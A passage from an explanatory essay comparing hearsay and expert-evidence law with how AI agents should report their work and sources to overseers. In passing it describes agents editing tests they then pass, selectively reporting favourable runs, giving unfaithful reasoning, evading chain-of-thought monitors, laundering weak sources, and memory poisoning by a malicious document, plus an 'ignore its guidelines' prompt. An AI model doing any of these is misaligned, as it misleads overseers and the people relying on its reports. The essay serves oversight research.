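Second-hand statements often contain other second-hand statements. A police report may repeat what a bystander told the officer, and the bystander may have heard it from somebody else. Under Rule 805, such a report is admissible only if each layer falls under a hearsay exception. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court upheld the exclusion of a policeman's accident report. The officer wrote it as part of his job, but he hadn't seen the accident, and the people who told him about it had no duty to do so.

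There is a simple arithmetical reason for checking each layer. Suppose a user reports a bug, a maintainer summarises the report, and an agent summarises the maintainer. Each of them gets it right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and any one error spoils the claim, the chance that the agent's version is correct is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 per cent. After six links it is 53 per cent. The independence assumption matters less than one might think in the three-link case. If all three always went wrong on the same occasions, the figure would be 90 per cent, and if no two ever did, it would be 70. The other assumption could matter more, since a later link sometimes corrects an earlier one. A maintainer who reproduces the bug before writing about it has replaced the user's word with an observation.

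Rule 1002 shortens the chain by ordinarily requiring a party who wants to prove the content of a document, recording or photograph to produce the original. The rule dates from a time when clerks copied documents by hand, and it is now fairly relaxed. A photocopy is usually acceptable under Rule 1003, and an accurate printout of electronic data counts as an original. If the original was lost without bad faith by the party, other evidence is allowed. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records too long to examine in court, but the party offering it must make the underlying records available to the other side.

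When an agent paraphrases a web page, the overseer has to rely on the agent's account of a document that it could have attached. The agent can easily fix this by attaching a saved copy of the page, with its address and the time of retrieval, and quoting the exact words it relied on. For the same reason, an agent's summary of a long log should come with the log. This guards against errors in copying but not against errors already in the original, because Rule 1002 concerns what a document contains, while the hearsay rule concerns whether to believe it.

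### The analyst who had left the lab

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a drugs case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered testimony from an expert who based his own opinion on somebody else's findings. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a crime laboratory, tested items that officers had found with Jason Smith and concluded that they contained methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. Rast left the laboratory before the trial. The prosecution called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who told the jury what Rast's records showed about her testing and then gave his "independent opinion" on each item.

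In criminal cases the Constitution gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, so the prosecution generally can't use an absent analyst's formal statements to prove what they assert. Arizona argued that Longoni had repeated Rast's statements only to show the basis of his opinion, meaning the facts, data and reasoning on which it rested. The Court rejected this argument. Rast's notes supported Longoni's opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution had offered them for their truth. The Court did not decide whether the notes were "testimonial", the formal kind of statement that the right covers, and sent the case back to Arizona.

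Earlier cases show what a substitute witness can't tell a court. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so a colleague testified about his certificate. The colleague knew how the test worked in general, but he could not tell the jury what the absent analyst had observed in this test, or whether misconduct had led to the leave. In *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), an expert matched a DNA profile to the defendant, but she had only the outside laboratory's word that the profile came from the victim's swabs.

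Companies now use one AI model to do the work and a second to review it. If the reviewer reads the first agent's notes and writes "I independently conclude that the fix works", it is in Longoni's position. Its reasoning may be its own, but if the notes describe a test that never ran, the review won't reveal that. To add evidence about the test, the reviewer has to run it or read a log that the first agent could not have written. It should also state which premises it took from the first agent, so that the overseer doesn't mistake the review for a second observation.

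The Court has also insisted that the constitutional right applies however reliable the evidence seems. Courts must exclude even very trustworthy statements of this kind if the defendant never had a chance to question the person who made them. The right protects criminal defendants. An overseer mostly cares about reliability, and can use an untested statement as long as it gets little weight.

### Do jurors overvalue hearsay?

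The case for excluding hearsay, rather than labelling it, would be strongest if jurors believed it too readily. Sevier writes in *Testing Tribe's Triangle* that policymakers have gone back and forth on whether the rule exists to make verdicts more accurate or trials fairer, and that the accuracy argument comes from Tribe's triangle.

Early experiments gave that argument little support. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1991) gave mock jurors versions of a criminal case with stronger or weaker hearsay, and found that its strength did not significantly affect their verdicts. Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida, in *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence* (1992), found that mock jurors gave hearsay less weight than eyewitness testimony. People are more trusting in other settings. In a 1997 study, Jonathan Golding and colleagues had mock jurors in a child sexual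 assault case read testimony from an adult who repeated the child's account. The jurors largely believed it, and it made them more likely to think the defendant guilty.

The jurors in these experiments could tell that the testimony was second-hand because the witness was openly repeating what someone else had said. Readers of AI reports often can't tell. An agent that has read "rounding is unsafe" on a forum may write "rounding is unsafe" without mentioning the forum, so the reader has no reason to discount it. Even if people handle hearsay quite well when it is labelled, someone still has to label it.

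### Is a machine's output hearsay?

Under the current Federal Rules of Evidence, a machine's output is not hearsay. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, so a thermometer reading or a chatbot's answer falls outside the definition. Legal scholars disagree about whether this distinction is sensible.

Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, just as human testimony does. A breath-testing device can be wrong because its designers built in a false assumption, its display is unclear, or its analysis is unsound. Roth called these "black box dangers", by analogy with the hearsay dangers. She thought courts had tried to force machines into categories made for other things, which left juries unable to judge them properly. She proposed giving the other side better tools, such as access to the machine before trial and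 the chance to test it. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she grouped machines with animals and absent declarants. Cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of these sources, and she argues that the rules don't give litigants enough other ways to challenge them.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The abstract of his forthcoming article, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), describes a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No current rule squarely prevents this, though the officer could not testify that a neighbour had reached the same conclusion. Bellin's change would exclude both statements by default, but admit deserving AI statements under the existing exceptions.

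The committee that drafts federal amendments took the opposite view. According to Furman, it reasoned that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process can't be cross-examined. The committee regards AI output as closer to expert opinion, and under its draft Rule 707, courts would test that output for reliability.

Bellin has the stronger argument about the officer's testimony. The officer is passing on claims from a source without being able to answer for them, which the hearsay rule is meant to prevent. But the committee is right about the remedy. When the declarant is a neighbour, the hearsay rule puts pressure on the lawyer to bring the neighbour to court, but bringing ChatGPT to court would achieve much less. The exceptions that Bellin wants to reuse would also need rewriting, because many of them depend on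 human motives. Roth's approach is the most useful of the three for an overseer, because it treats the machine as a source whose credibility matters and calls for records and tests, which an overseer can often get.

### Does the cited page support the claim?

AI systems that search the web usually give links, but these help with the problem of second-hand claims only if the linked pages support what the system wrote. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested this for medical questions with SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Like FActScore, their program splits each answer into statements, but it checks them against the linked pages. Doctors doing the same task agreed with the program 88 per cent of the time.

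Across seven models, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained something that the linked pages did not support. Even with the best performer, GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. Those models are now old, and the current rate may well be much lower. But a link by itself still proves little, and an overseer can check in an afternoon whether a new model's links support its statements.

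Newer tests separate failures that a single support score would combine. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) mentions an audit of research agents that scores both whether a citation is accessible and whether the agent represents it faithfully. It also mentions FORCEBENCH, which looks for passages that are relevant but too weak to support the claim, as when a page says that a function "may" misround and the agent writes that it does. But a citation can pass both tests and still mislead the reader if the cited page repeats a guess from another page.

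### Five pages, one forum post

Jiao and colleagues built a test around that last problem. They give a model five web pages about something invented, such as the founding date of a town called Veramoor. All five pages give the year as 1204, but all trace back to a single weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum or a satirical article. The model can see which page cites which. If it answers that the date is established, the researchers call this "laundering". Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, drafted the cases, and the researchers kept 100 that passed a set of checks. Of these, 96 have a matching version in which at least two independent records support the claim.

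Suppose a page giving the date as 1204 is three times as likely to exist if the date is right as if it is wrong, and the odds start at 1 to 1. Five independent pages would raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If four of the pages copied the fifth, they add nothing, and the odds are 3 to 1. A reader who treats all five as independent will be almost certain of the date when he should be 75 per cent sure.

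Seven of the twelve models that Jiao and colleagues tested laundered between 29 and 96 per cent of the weak cases. The worst was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, laundered at most 5 per cent. They also accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the well-supported versions, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates. Among the six models that laundered most, 79 per cent of the laundered answers cited agreement between sources. People make a similar mistake, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that we are more inclined to believe a statement we have heard several times.

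In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that the original source no longer looked like a guess. They made two versions that differed only in two citations, so that the pages all traced back to one origin in the first version and to two in the second. GPT-5.5 labelled the claim established in 4 of 100 cases with one origin and 93 of 100 with two, which is the right pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 68 to only 75, and GPT-4o accepted the claim every time in both versions. Haiku had scored well in the first test because the origin sounded unreliable. It mostly wasn't tracing the citations, so it would probably have accepted a guess written in the style of an official register.

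No model has read about the invented towns before, but they can't show how often this happens on the real web. The test also makes tracing easier, because every page lists what it cites, while real pages often copy without a link. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 documented cases of false or unsourced claims that spread by copying. In at least six, an unsourced edit to Wikipedia spread to other sites, and the Wikipedia article later cited those sites as its evidence.

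### Labels that survive a handoff

Large AI systems pass information between models, and a warning can get lost on the way. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak cases as weak or circular. When they had it write a summary and answer the question from the summary alone, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. It had left its correct judgement out of the summary. After they attached its own label to the summary, it called only 3 of the claims established.

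Labels from a better judge worked even better. Four cheap OpenAI models, each given a summary and a correct label by Claude Opus, accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. The label worked equally well in a computer format or as a fixed English sentence. A free-form instruction to mention the source's weakness worked less well, because the summaries sometimes added needless doubts about good claims. But the models followed wrong labels just as readily. When a weaker model mislabelled 41 of the cases, they accepted the claims in nearly all of them. An overseer who adopts such labels therefore needs to test whatever assigns them, on well-supported claims as well as weak ones.

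Much also depends on how the format defines its labels. In an early version of their work, Jiao and colleagues asked models to say how each person in a story had learned of a crime. Their prompt defined "told" as hearing it from a specific named person, and "rumor" as hearing it from a crowd. Suppose Ana sees a theft and tells Ben, who tells Cara. Cara heard it from a named person, so the models put her in the same class as Ben, who had it from the eyewitness. The models were following the definition, though they seemed unable to trace sources. The corrected version asks whether the person heard it from someone who had witnessed the event. Several models then made no mistakes, but others still did. GPT-4o-mini misclassified 44 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand, even in simple stories.

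*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar idea for agents that keep a memory between sessions. Such an agent might read a malicious document stating that the user likes to share data publicly, store this as a fact about the user, and weeks later announce, "You asked me to share this information publicly." To prevent this, He and Yu propose recording each claim's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who or what passed it on, and giving it a type, such as observed event, attributed report, unverified search result or hypothesis. The agent may build new claims from old ones, but nothing that rests on an unverified search result can become an observation or an attributed report. Even an authenticated message from the user can support only the claim that the user said it.

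He and Yu also define when two claims corroborate each other. Let R(u) be the set of original sources to which claim u traces back, counting only sources that the system's policy recognises. Then u and v are independent only if R(u) and R(v) are both non-empty and have no member in common. All five Veramoor pages trace back to the same forum post, so no two of them are independent. The test is strict enough that two laboratories' claims fail it if both cite the same textbook, even when each laboratory made its own measurement and the second adds evidence. For a safety check, missing real corroboration is probably better than accepting false corroboration.

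In a set of 24 cases, the system rejected all 19 unsafe claims and passed the five good ones. A simpler rule that checked only source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. He and Yu wrote the cases by hand to check that the system follows its own rules. The test used no language model, so it doesn't show how often a model would assign the wrong type.

### Can models apply the legal definition?

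In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested eleven models on 94 short hearsay problems in December 2025. In one problem, a witness gives hearsay when she testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, because the lawyer wants to prove that he was. In another, the lawyer wants to prove that Arthur knew English, using evidence that he told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This evidence isn't hearsay, because it shows that Arthur knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

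With a few worked examples, the models averaged 73 per cent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Sadowski and Chudziak then made them answer each part of the question separately, such as whether the statement came from outside court and whether the lawyer was offering it to prove that it was true, and had a logic program combine the answers. The average rose only to 76, though some models changed much more, with o3 rising from 68 to 85 and Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 74 to 58. The average was nearly the same when the models combined the answers themselves, so most of the mistakes came from misreading the situation.

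Newer models would presumably do better, but an AI report can avoid the hardest part of the legal question anyway. In court, the purpose of a statement depends on what a lawyer is trying to prove, which a model has to infer from a brief description. An agent writing a report can state what it is using the source for.

### The maintainers' warning

The sentence about the maintainers has all of these problems. The agent uses it to support the claim that the fix was needed, so it is hearsay. "Unsafe" is ambiguous, because programmers use the word for security holes and memory errors as well as for wrong answers. The maintainers may want people to move to a new version. They may not have tested the function themselves, and the agent may have found their view on a page that somebody else wrote.

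Suppose the overseer asks for the page, and it turns out to be a notice from the maintainers about an earlier version of the library. The agent could then have written:

> This claim is second-hand. The maintainers' notice for version 3.1 (saved copy attached) warns that the old function "may misround half-cents". It cites one user's bug report and no test. Three other pages repeat the notice, so I count all four as one source. We run version 3.4, and I have not tested the function there.

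This claim is much weaker than the original but more useful. The overseer can see that it comes from one user, that nobody has confirmed it for the version in use, and that it is easy to test. Once someone has run the old function on a few hundred amounts that end in half a cent and checked the results, what the maintainers said no longer matters much.

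## What must an expert disclose, and what would an AI's report contain?

The last two sentences of the rounding report, on what caused the overcharges and whether the fix is safe, are opinions. A witness who gives an opinion based on specialised knowledge usually has to disclose the opinion and its basis in writing before trial, so the other side can prepare to challenge it. Lawyers have argued for decades about what this disclosure must contain, and much of what they settled on would suit an AI's report.

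### What the rules ask for

In United States federal civil cases, Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the procedure rules covers experts whom a party has hired for the case, and also, as the law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) explains, employees who regularly testify as part of their job. Their reports must contain:

- every opinion the witness will express, with the basis and reasons
- the facts or data the witness considered
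- any exhibits that will summarise or support the opinions
- the witness's qualifications, including ten years of publications
- the cases in which the witness has testified as an expert in the past four years
- what the witness is being paid

Data that a witness "considered" can include data she looked at and set aside. In *Klein v. Federal Insurance Co* (2014), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled that it was not enough for an insurer's expert to list the materials she "reviewed and relied upon", because the other side might use whatever she had discarded to challenge her. The other side also complained that she identified some documents only by a number and ".pdf", and that the insurer delivered them nearly three months late, on an unsearchable disc.

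The judge could have excluded her evidence, but he gave the insurer 60 days to produce a complete report and extended the other side's deadline to reply. Other parties are treated less leniently. Under Rule 37(c)(1), which Faegre Drinker's *Failure to Fully Disclose Expert Opinions Results in Summary Judgment* (2021) quotes, a party can't use what it failed to disclose unless the failure was harmless or substantially justified.

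If an agent runs the tests four times and reports only the fourth run, it has considered four runs but relied on one. An overseer would want to know about all four.

In English criminal courts, Rule 19.4 of the Criminal Procedure Rules (*Part 19 Expert Evidence*) requires experts to make clear which facts they know at first hand. An expert who relies on a laboratory test that someone else did for the case must name that person, give their qualifications, and certify that they had personal knowledge of the test. Where specialists disagree, the report must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view.

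Rule 19.3 also requires the party using the expert to give notice, with the report, of anything it knows of that might reasonably undermine the opinion. On request, it must let the other side inspect the records of any test and the thing tested. (This is the 2020 text, which new rules replaced in October 2025. *A Guide to the Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) lists no change to this part.) The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) now also requires experts to disclose relevant official warnings, and past findings against them even if they have since corrected the problem.

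An AI's developer would have to supply some of this information. For example, the developer may know that a model version tends to edit tests it can't pass, but the model may not have that information.

English judges had set out many of these duties before the rules did. In *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), an insurance case about a ship, Mr Justice Cresswell listed seven, which the Expert Witness Institute reproduces on its *Ikarian Reefer* page. Experts must work independently and never act as advocates. They must state their assumptions without leaving out facts that count against them, say when a question falls outside their expertise, and call an opinion provisional if they have too little data. They must also hand over their calculations and measurements, and tell the other side if they change their minds. That last duty is useful for AI agents, which often keep working after they report.

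*Expert Evidence*, a lecture by the UK Supreme Court judge Hodge (2017), describes a more specific requirement from a group of appeals about gang shootings in Bermuda. A police sergeant had given expert evidence on the gangs, based partly on a database he shared with colleagues. The appeal judges accepted his evidence but advised that an officer in his position must give the source of the particular piece of information, not simply say that he has sources A, B and C. An AI report that listed twelve links at the bottom without matching them to its claims would not meet that standard.

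### Can the reader test the conclusion?

An expert could disclose everything on these lists and still be asking the court to take his word for it. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), Lord Cooper wrote that experts must give the judge or jury "the necessary scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions", so that the judge or jury can apply those criteria to the facts. He also wrote that a scientist's "bare ipse dixit", or mere say-so, would normally carry little weight, however eminent the scientist.

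Australian courts took this further in *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), where Justice Heydon held that experts must explain the intellectual basis of their opinions so that the court can assess those opinions independently, according to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Makita (Australia) Pty Ltd v Sprowles* (2001).

The High Court of Australia's *Dasreef Pty Limited v Hawchar* (2011) shows how a number can go wrong when nobody does this. Nawaf Hawchar, a stonemason with the lung disease silicosis, sued his employer. Kenneth Basden, a chemist and engineer, wrote a report for him that put the dust near the cutting wheel at something like a thousand times the permitted level. Basden later said this was "only a ballpark", meant to explain why he recommended a better respirator. He could recall seeing people dry-cut sandstone in this way only once.

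The trial judge used the figure as a measurement. The legal limit was an average of 0.2 milligrams of dust per cubic metre over a 40-hour week. The judge assumed that the mask cut the dust by a factor of 50 and that Hawchar spent 30 minutes a day cutting, or 2.5 hours a week:

1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 4 mg/m³ inside the mask

4 × 2.5 ÷ 40 = 0.25 mg/m³ averaged over the week

That is above the limit. But Basden had spoken of 500 or 1,000 times the permitted level, and with 500 the answer is 0.125, comfortably below it. The High Court held that the judge could not use the estimate in this way, because nobody had shown that Basden's training or experience equipped him to measure such exposure. (Hawchar still won, since nobody disputed that he had silicosis or that only silica dust causes it.)

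Basden had been fairly open about what his number was for, but that didn't help him once the number was used outside his report. The same could easily happen with an agent's guess that a bug affects "about 5 per cent of bills" if someone in finance uses it to budget for refunds. A report should therefore mark each figure as measured or estimated, and state its purpose.

It is less clear how much of the basis for an opinion an expert must prove. Australia's Law Reform Commission argued in 1985 against requiring proof of every underlying fact. Experts rely on technicians, colleagues and years of reading, and proving all of that would take too long. Heydon, by then on the High Court, disagreed in a separate judgment in *Dasreef*. He thought the common law required evidence of the facts of the particular case but let experts draw on their general learning without proving it. His distinction seems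 about right for agents. An agent needn't prove that computers store some decimal fractions inexactly, but it should attach the disputed bills.

### Phrases examiners may not use

An expert can disclose everything and still describe a weak result in strong words. American forensic examiners used to tell juries that they held their conclusions to "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which isn't a measurement, though it sounds like one. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Uncertainty Ahead*, the Attorney General's office told federal laboratories to drop the phrase in September 2016.

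The Justice Department has since issued uniform language for separate forensic disciplines. Its fingerprint version forbids examiners to claim 100 per cent certainty, or to say that the method is infallible or has a zero error rate. They also may not cite how many comparisons they have made in their careers as a measure of accuracy. An examiner who has made 50,000 comparisons usually doesn't know how many were wrong. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Reasonable Degree of Scientific Certainty Documents* include a similar federal text for firearms, in effect since August 2023.

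Agents would need much the same list. They could not write "fully verified", "guaranteed" or "I have fixed thousands of bugs like this one" in their reports.

A list of banned phrases has limits, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* welcomes the bans but objects that the same documents let examiners report that they know the source of a trace and then surround this with statements of uncertainty. It also objects that the documents seem to let examiners round small probabilities down to zero. A juror who hears that the print is the defendant's will probably think the match is certain, whichever words the examiner has avoided. It would help if examiners said how strong the evidence is.

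### What is a pass worth?

The standard way to do this is with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose a set of tests passes 95 per cent of good fixes and 10 per cent of bad ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. If the overseer put the odds on a good fix at 4 to 1 beforehand, a pass raises them to 4 × 9.5 = 38 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

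Of 1,000 such fixes, 800 are good and 200 are bad. The tests pass 760 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so 760 of the 780 that pass are good. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1:18, which lowers the odds that a fix is good from 4:1 to 2:9 and the probability to about 18 per cent.

The chance that a passing fix is bad depends on how often the agent's fixes are good, as well as on the tests. In this example the chance is under 3 per cent. With the same tests, it would be about 30 per cent for an agent whose fixes are usually wrong, with prior odds of 1 to 4 that a fix is good. People often misread "only 10 per cent of bad fixes pass" as "a fix that passes has a 10 per cent chance of being bad".

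For this reason the agent should report the ratio and leave the prior odds to the overseer. An expert who announces "97 per cent" has assumed some prior, and the reader can't tell which. The overseer can also combine several checks by multiplying their ratios, if the checks, unlike the web pages about Veramoor, are independent. A second, independent set of tests with the same ratio would raise the odds to 361 to 1.

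The report should also say how many known bad fixes the ratio is based on, because a small sample makes the ratio uncertain. If the 10 per cent comes from 20 bad fixes, of which two passed, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. At 32 per cent, the ratio is only 3 and the final odds are 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. That is below the 95 per cent an overseer would want if a bad release did nineteen times as much harm as a delay.

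### The rounding report as a form

These requirements fit into a form with two parts, one for the whole job and one for each claim. The agent might fill in the first part like this (the details are invented, as the original report was):

| Field | Where it comes from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task and materials | Rule 19.4 | Find out why some customers paid too much. I received the billing code, 1,000 disputed bills and last month's bill records. |
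| Author and record | Rules 19.4 and 26 | Model name and version, with a list of tools. Nobody has measured my error rate on billing repairs. |
| Considered but not relied on | Rule 26 | Three earlier test runs, with five, two and one failures. A forum thread that blamed the tax table. |
| Other explanations | Rule 19.4 | The order of discount and tax could cause similar errors. I kept it fixed when I tested the rounding. |
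| Evidence against my conclusions | Rule 19.3, *The Ikarian Reefer* | I edited one of the 212 tests because it expected the old rounding. I can't explain 60 of the disputed bills. |
| Checks not done | *The Ikarian Reefer* | Refunds, annual invoices, and the old function in the library version we run. |
| Outside my competence | *The Ikarian Reefer* | How much risk the company should accept. Which rounding method its contracts require. |
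| Changes since the tests | *The Ikarian Reefer* | None. The code I delivered is version 4f2a, which is the version I tested. |

The second part replaces each of the five original sentences:

| Claim | Basis | Limits | Strength | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I replaced the rounding function for monthly bills. | Observed: record of the code before and after | Two other functions also round, and I left them alone. | Direct record | Compare the two versions. |
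| On version 4f2a, 212 tests passed, none failed, and the run skipped six. | Observed: the test server's log | The skipped tests cover refunds. | Ratio of 9.5 for a good fix, from 200 good and 200 bad past fixes. The company measured it before I edited a test. | Read the log, restore the edited test and rerun. |
| The maintainers' notice for version 3.1 warns that the old function "may misround half-cents". | Second-hand: saved copy of the page | It cites one user and no test. We run version 3.4. | Weak, with no measured ratio | Find the words on the page, then test the function. |
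| Replacing only the rounding step removes the overcharge on 940 of the 1,000 disputed bills. | Inference: old and new amounts for each bill | It doesn't explain the other 60. | Strong for the 940, with no measured ratio | Rerun the comparison. |
| None of last month's 52,000 undisputed bills changed by more than a cent. | Computed: old and new amounts for each bill | One month only, with no refunds | Meets the company's stated condition for "safe". The company decides whether to deploy. | Rerun the comparison. |

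The original report was 29 words long, and this one is many times longer. The surrounding software could supply much of it, and routine jobs would need less. The High Court of Australia similarly said in *Dasreef* that a specialist doctor giving an ordinary diagnosis will need to explain very little. But a busy overseer should at least read the row on evidence against the conclusions. There they would learn that the agent changed one of the tests it then passed, which nobody could have guessed from "All 212 tests pass". The change may have been reasonable, but it means that the company measured its ratio of 9.5 on a slightly different set of tests.

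### Which fields need trust?

Software can check much of this form without understanding it. It can confirm that every field has an entry, that the log shows 212 passes, that the delivered code is the version in the log, and that the quoted words appear on the saved page, and it can rerun both comparisons. A list of sources is also easy to check. The Nora Foundation's *An Engineer's Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* mentions *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), in which a federal judge in Minnesota struck out an expert's declaration because it cited sources that didn't exist.

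The foundation promotes its own format, which has some good ideas. Each item of evidence carries a digital fingerprint, so that a recipient can detect any alteration, and the report lists the checks that the system declined to do. But the guide also wrongly suggests that rerunning a program on the same data and getting the same output demonstrates a known error rate. A program that misreads every date will misread them identically each time, so one has to compare its output with known right answers to measure its error rate.

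The software can fill in only part of the field for material that the agent considered but did not rely on. The tool log shows which tests the agent ran and which pages it opened, so the software should fill in that part. It can't list an idea that the agent dropped without writing it down.

The overseer has to take other entries mostly on trust. If the agent writes "none" under other explanations, there is no record to check this against, so the overseer has to think of an explanation the agent missed. The same goes for the agent's reasons. In the form above, the agent says it edited the test because the test expected the old rounding, but the log proves only that it made the edit.

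### Does the stated reason match the real one?

This is the weak point of the whole scheme. Human experts rationalise too, but with language models researchers can measure how often it happens.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with hints in the Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the reasoning gave some other route to the hinted answer.

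Those models are old now, and the result may apply less to long tasks than it seems to. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written notes to get through a complicated task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested such tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. I therefore expect an agent's working notes to be better evidence of its reasons than the tidy paragraph it writes at the end.

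Models also produce claims about themselves, such as "I am confident" or "I checked this carefully". In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that such a claim is evidence for what it reports only if the "I" refers to the system producing the sentence and the sentence depends on the state it describes. Her test case is consciousness. The finished version of OLMo 2, a small model whose training text is public, answered "Are you conscious?" with a denial 23 times out of 25. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times out of 25. When the prompt asked it for a diary entry written as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with details such as river walks and birdsong.

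Šekrst then looked for the source of the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in one large collection of training text, and in another it appears about once in every 3.6 billion tokens (word fragments). In the small set of example dialogues that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant, it appears more than 2,000 times per billion tokens. So the denials mostly reflect what developers chose to put in the examples. Šekrst stresses that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation.

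Her second condition is close to the likelihood ratio. If a model writes "I checked this carefully" equally often whether or not it checked, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is no evidence that it checked. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. An overseer can look up whether an agent opened a file, which nobody can do for whether a model is conscious. A developer could block access to the refund code in half of a set of trial runs and count how often the agent still reports having checked it.

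A false account of the agent's reasons does less damage when the overseer can test the conclusion without it. Comparing the 1,000 bills gives the same result whether the agent suspected the rounding from the start or got the idea from a forum. A false account matters more when the agent has chosen what to show. If the agent tried six months of records and reported only the one month in which nothing changed, the form could mislead the overseer even if every number in it were right.

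### Proofs that need no trusted author

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, an overseer hardly needs to rely on the author's honesty. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker checks whether each step follows from the ones before, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

Such proofs have long taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. An AI that writes the proofs can reduce that work. It might prove, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided the program runs as a single thread.

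The theorem applies only under those conditions, so it doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The overseer also has to trust the proof checker and the formal description of how the program behaves.

Above all, somebody has to decide what to prove. Suppose the agent proves that its new rounding function never changes an amount by more than half a cent. A function that rounds every half-cent up would satisfy that theorem, but on a million bills that each end in half a cent, it would overcharge customers by $5,000 in total. A better theorem would state the exact rounding rule in the customers' contracts. A person would have to read the contracts and translate the rule into formal terms. Even then, the proof would cover only what the new function does. To find out whether the old one caused last month's overcharges, someone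 would still have to recompute the bills.

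## How do courts test an expert's method, and how would an AI be tested?

Few of an AI's conclusions come with a formal proof, and the company can recompute the disputed bills only because it kept them. When an overseer can't check a conclusion directly, the next best option is to assess the method behind it. Judges face the same problem with expert witnesses. They rarely know enough toxicology or engineering to say whether an opinion is right, so they examine how the witness reached it and decide whether the jury may hear it, a duty lawyers call *gatekeeping*.

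### From general acceptance to reliability

When James Frye went on trial for murder in Washington, his lawyers offered an early lie-detector test as evidence. The psychologist William Marston had taken Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The trial judge would not let Marston testify or repeat the test in front of the jury. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court agreed, holding that the principle behind such evidence must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

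Judges can apply this test without understanding the science, because they only have to find out what specialists think. But the test excludes a sound new method until specialists accept it, and it also admits an unsound method if they all believe in it. The result also depends heavily on which specialists the judge asks. A judge who asks polygraph examiners about the polygraph, for example, will find that they accept it.

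The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though some states, including New York, still use the old test. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier data. The lower courts excluded the families' evidence because their experts' methods were not generally accepted.

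The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable, and that general acceptance is only one sign of reliability. It suggested that judges consider:

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
2. whether other specialists have reviewed it, usually through publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether standards control how people use it
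5. whether the field generally accepts it

The Court called the inquiry flexible and told judges to look at experts' methods, not their conclusions. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, that court excluded the families' experts again in 1995. It added its own factor, whether the experts had done their research independently or only to testify.

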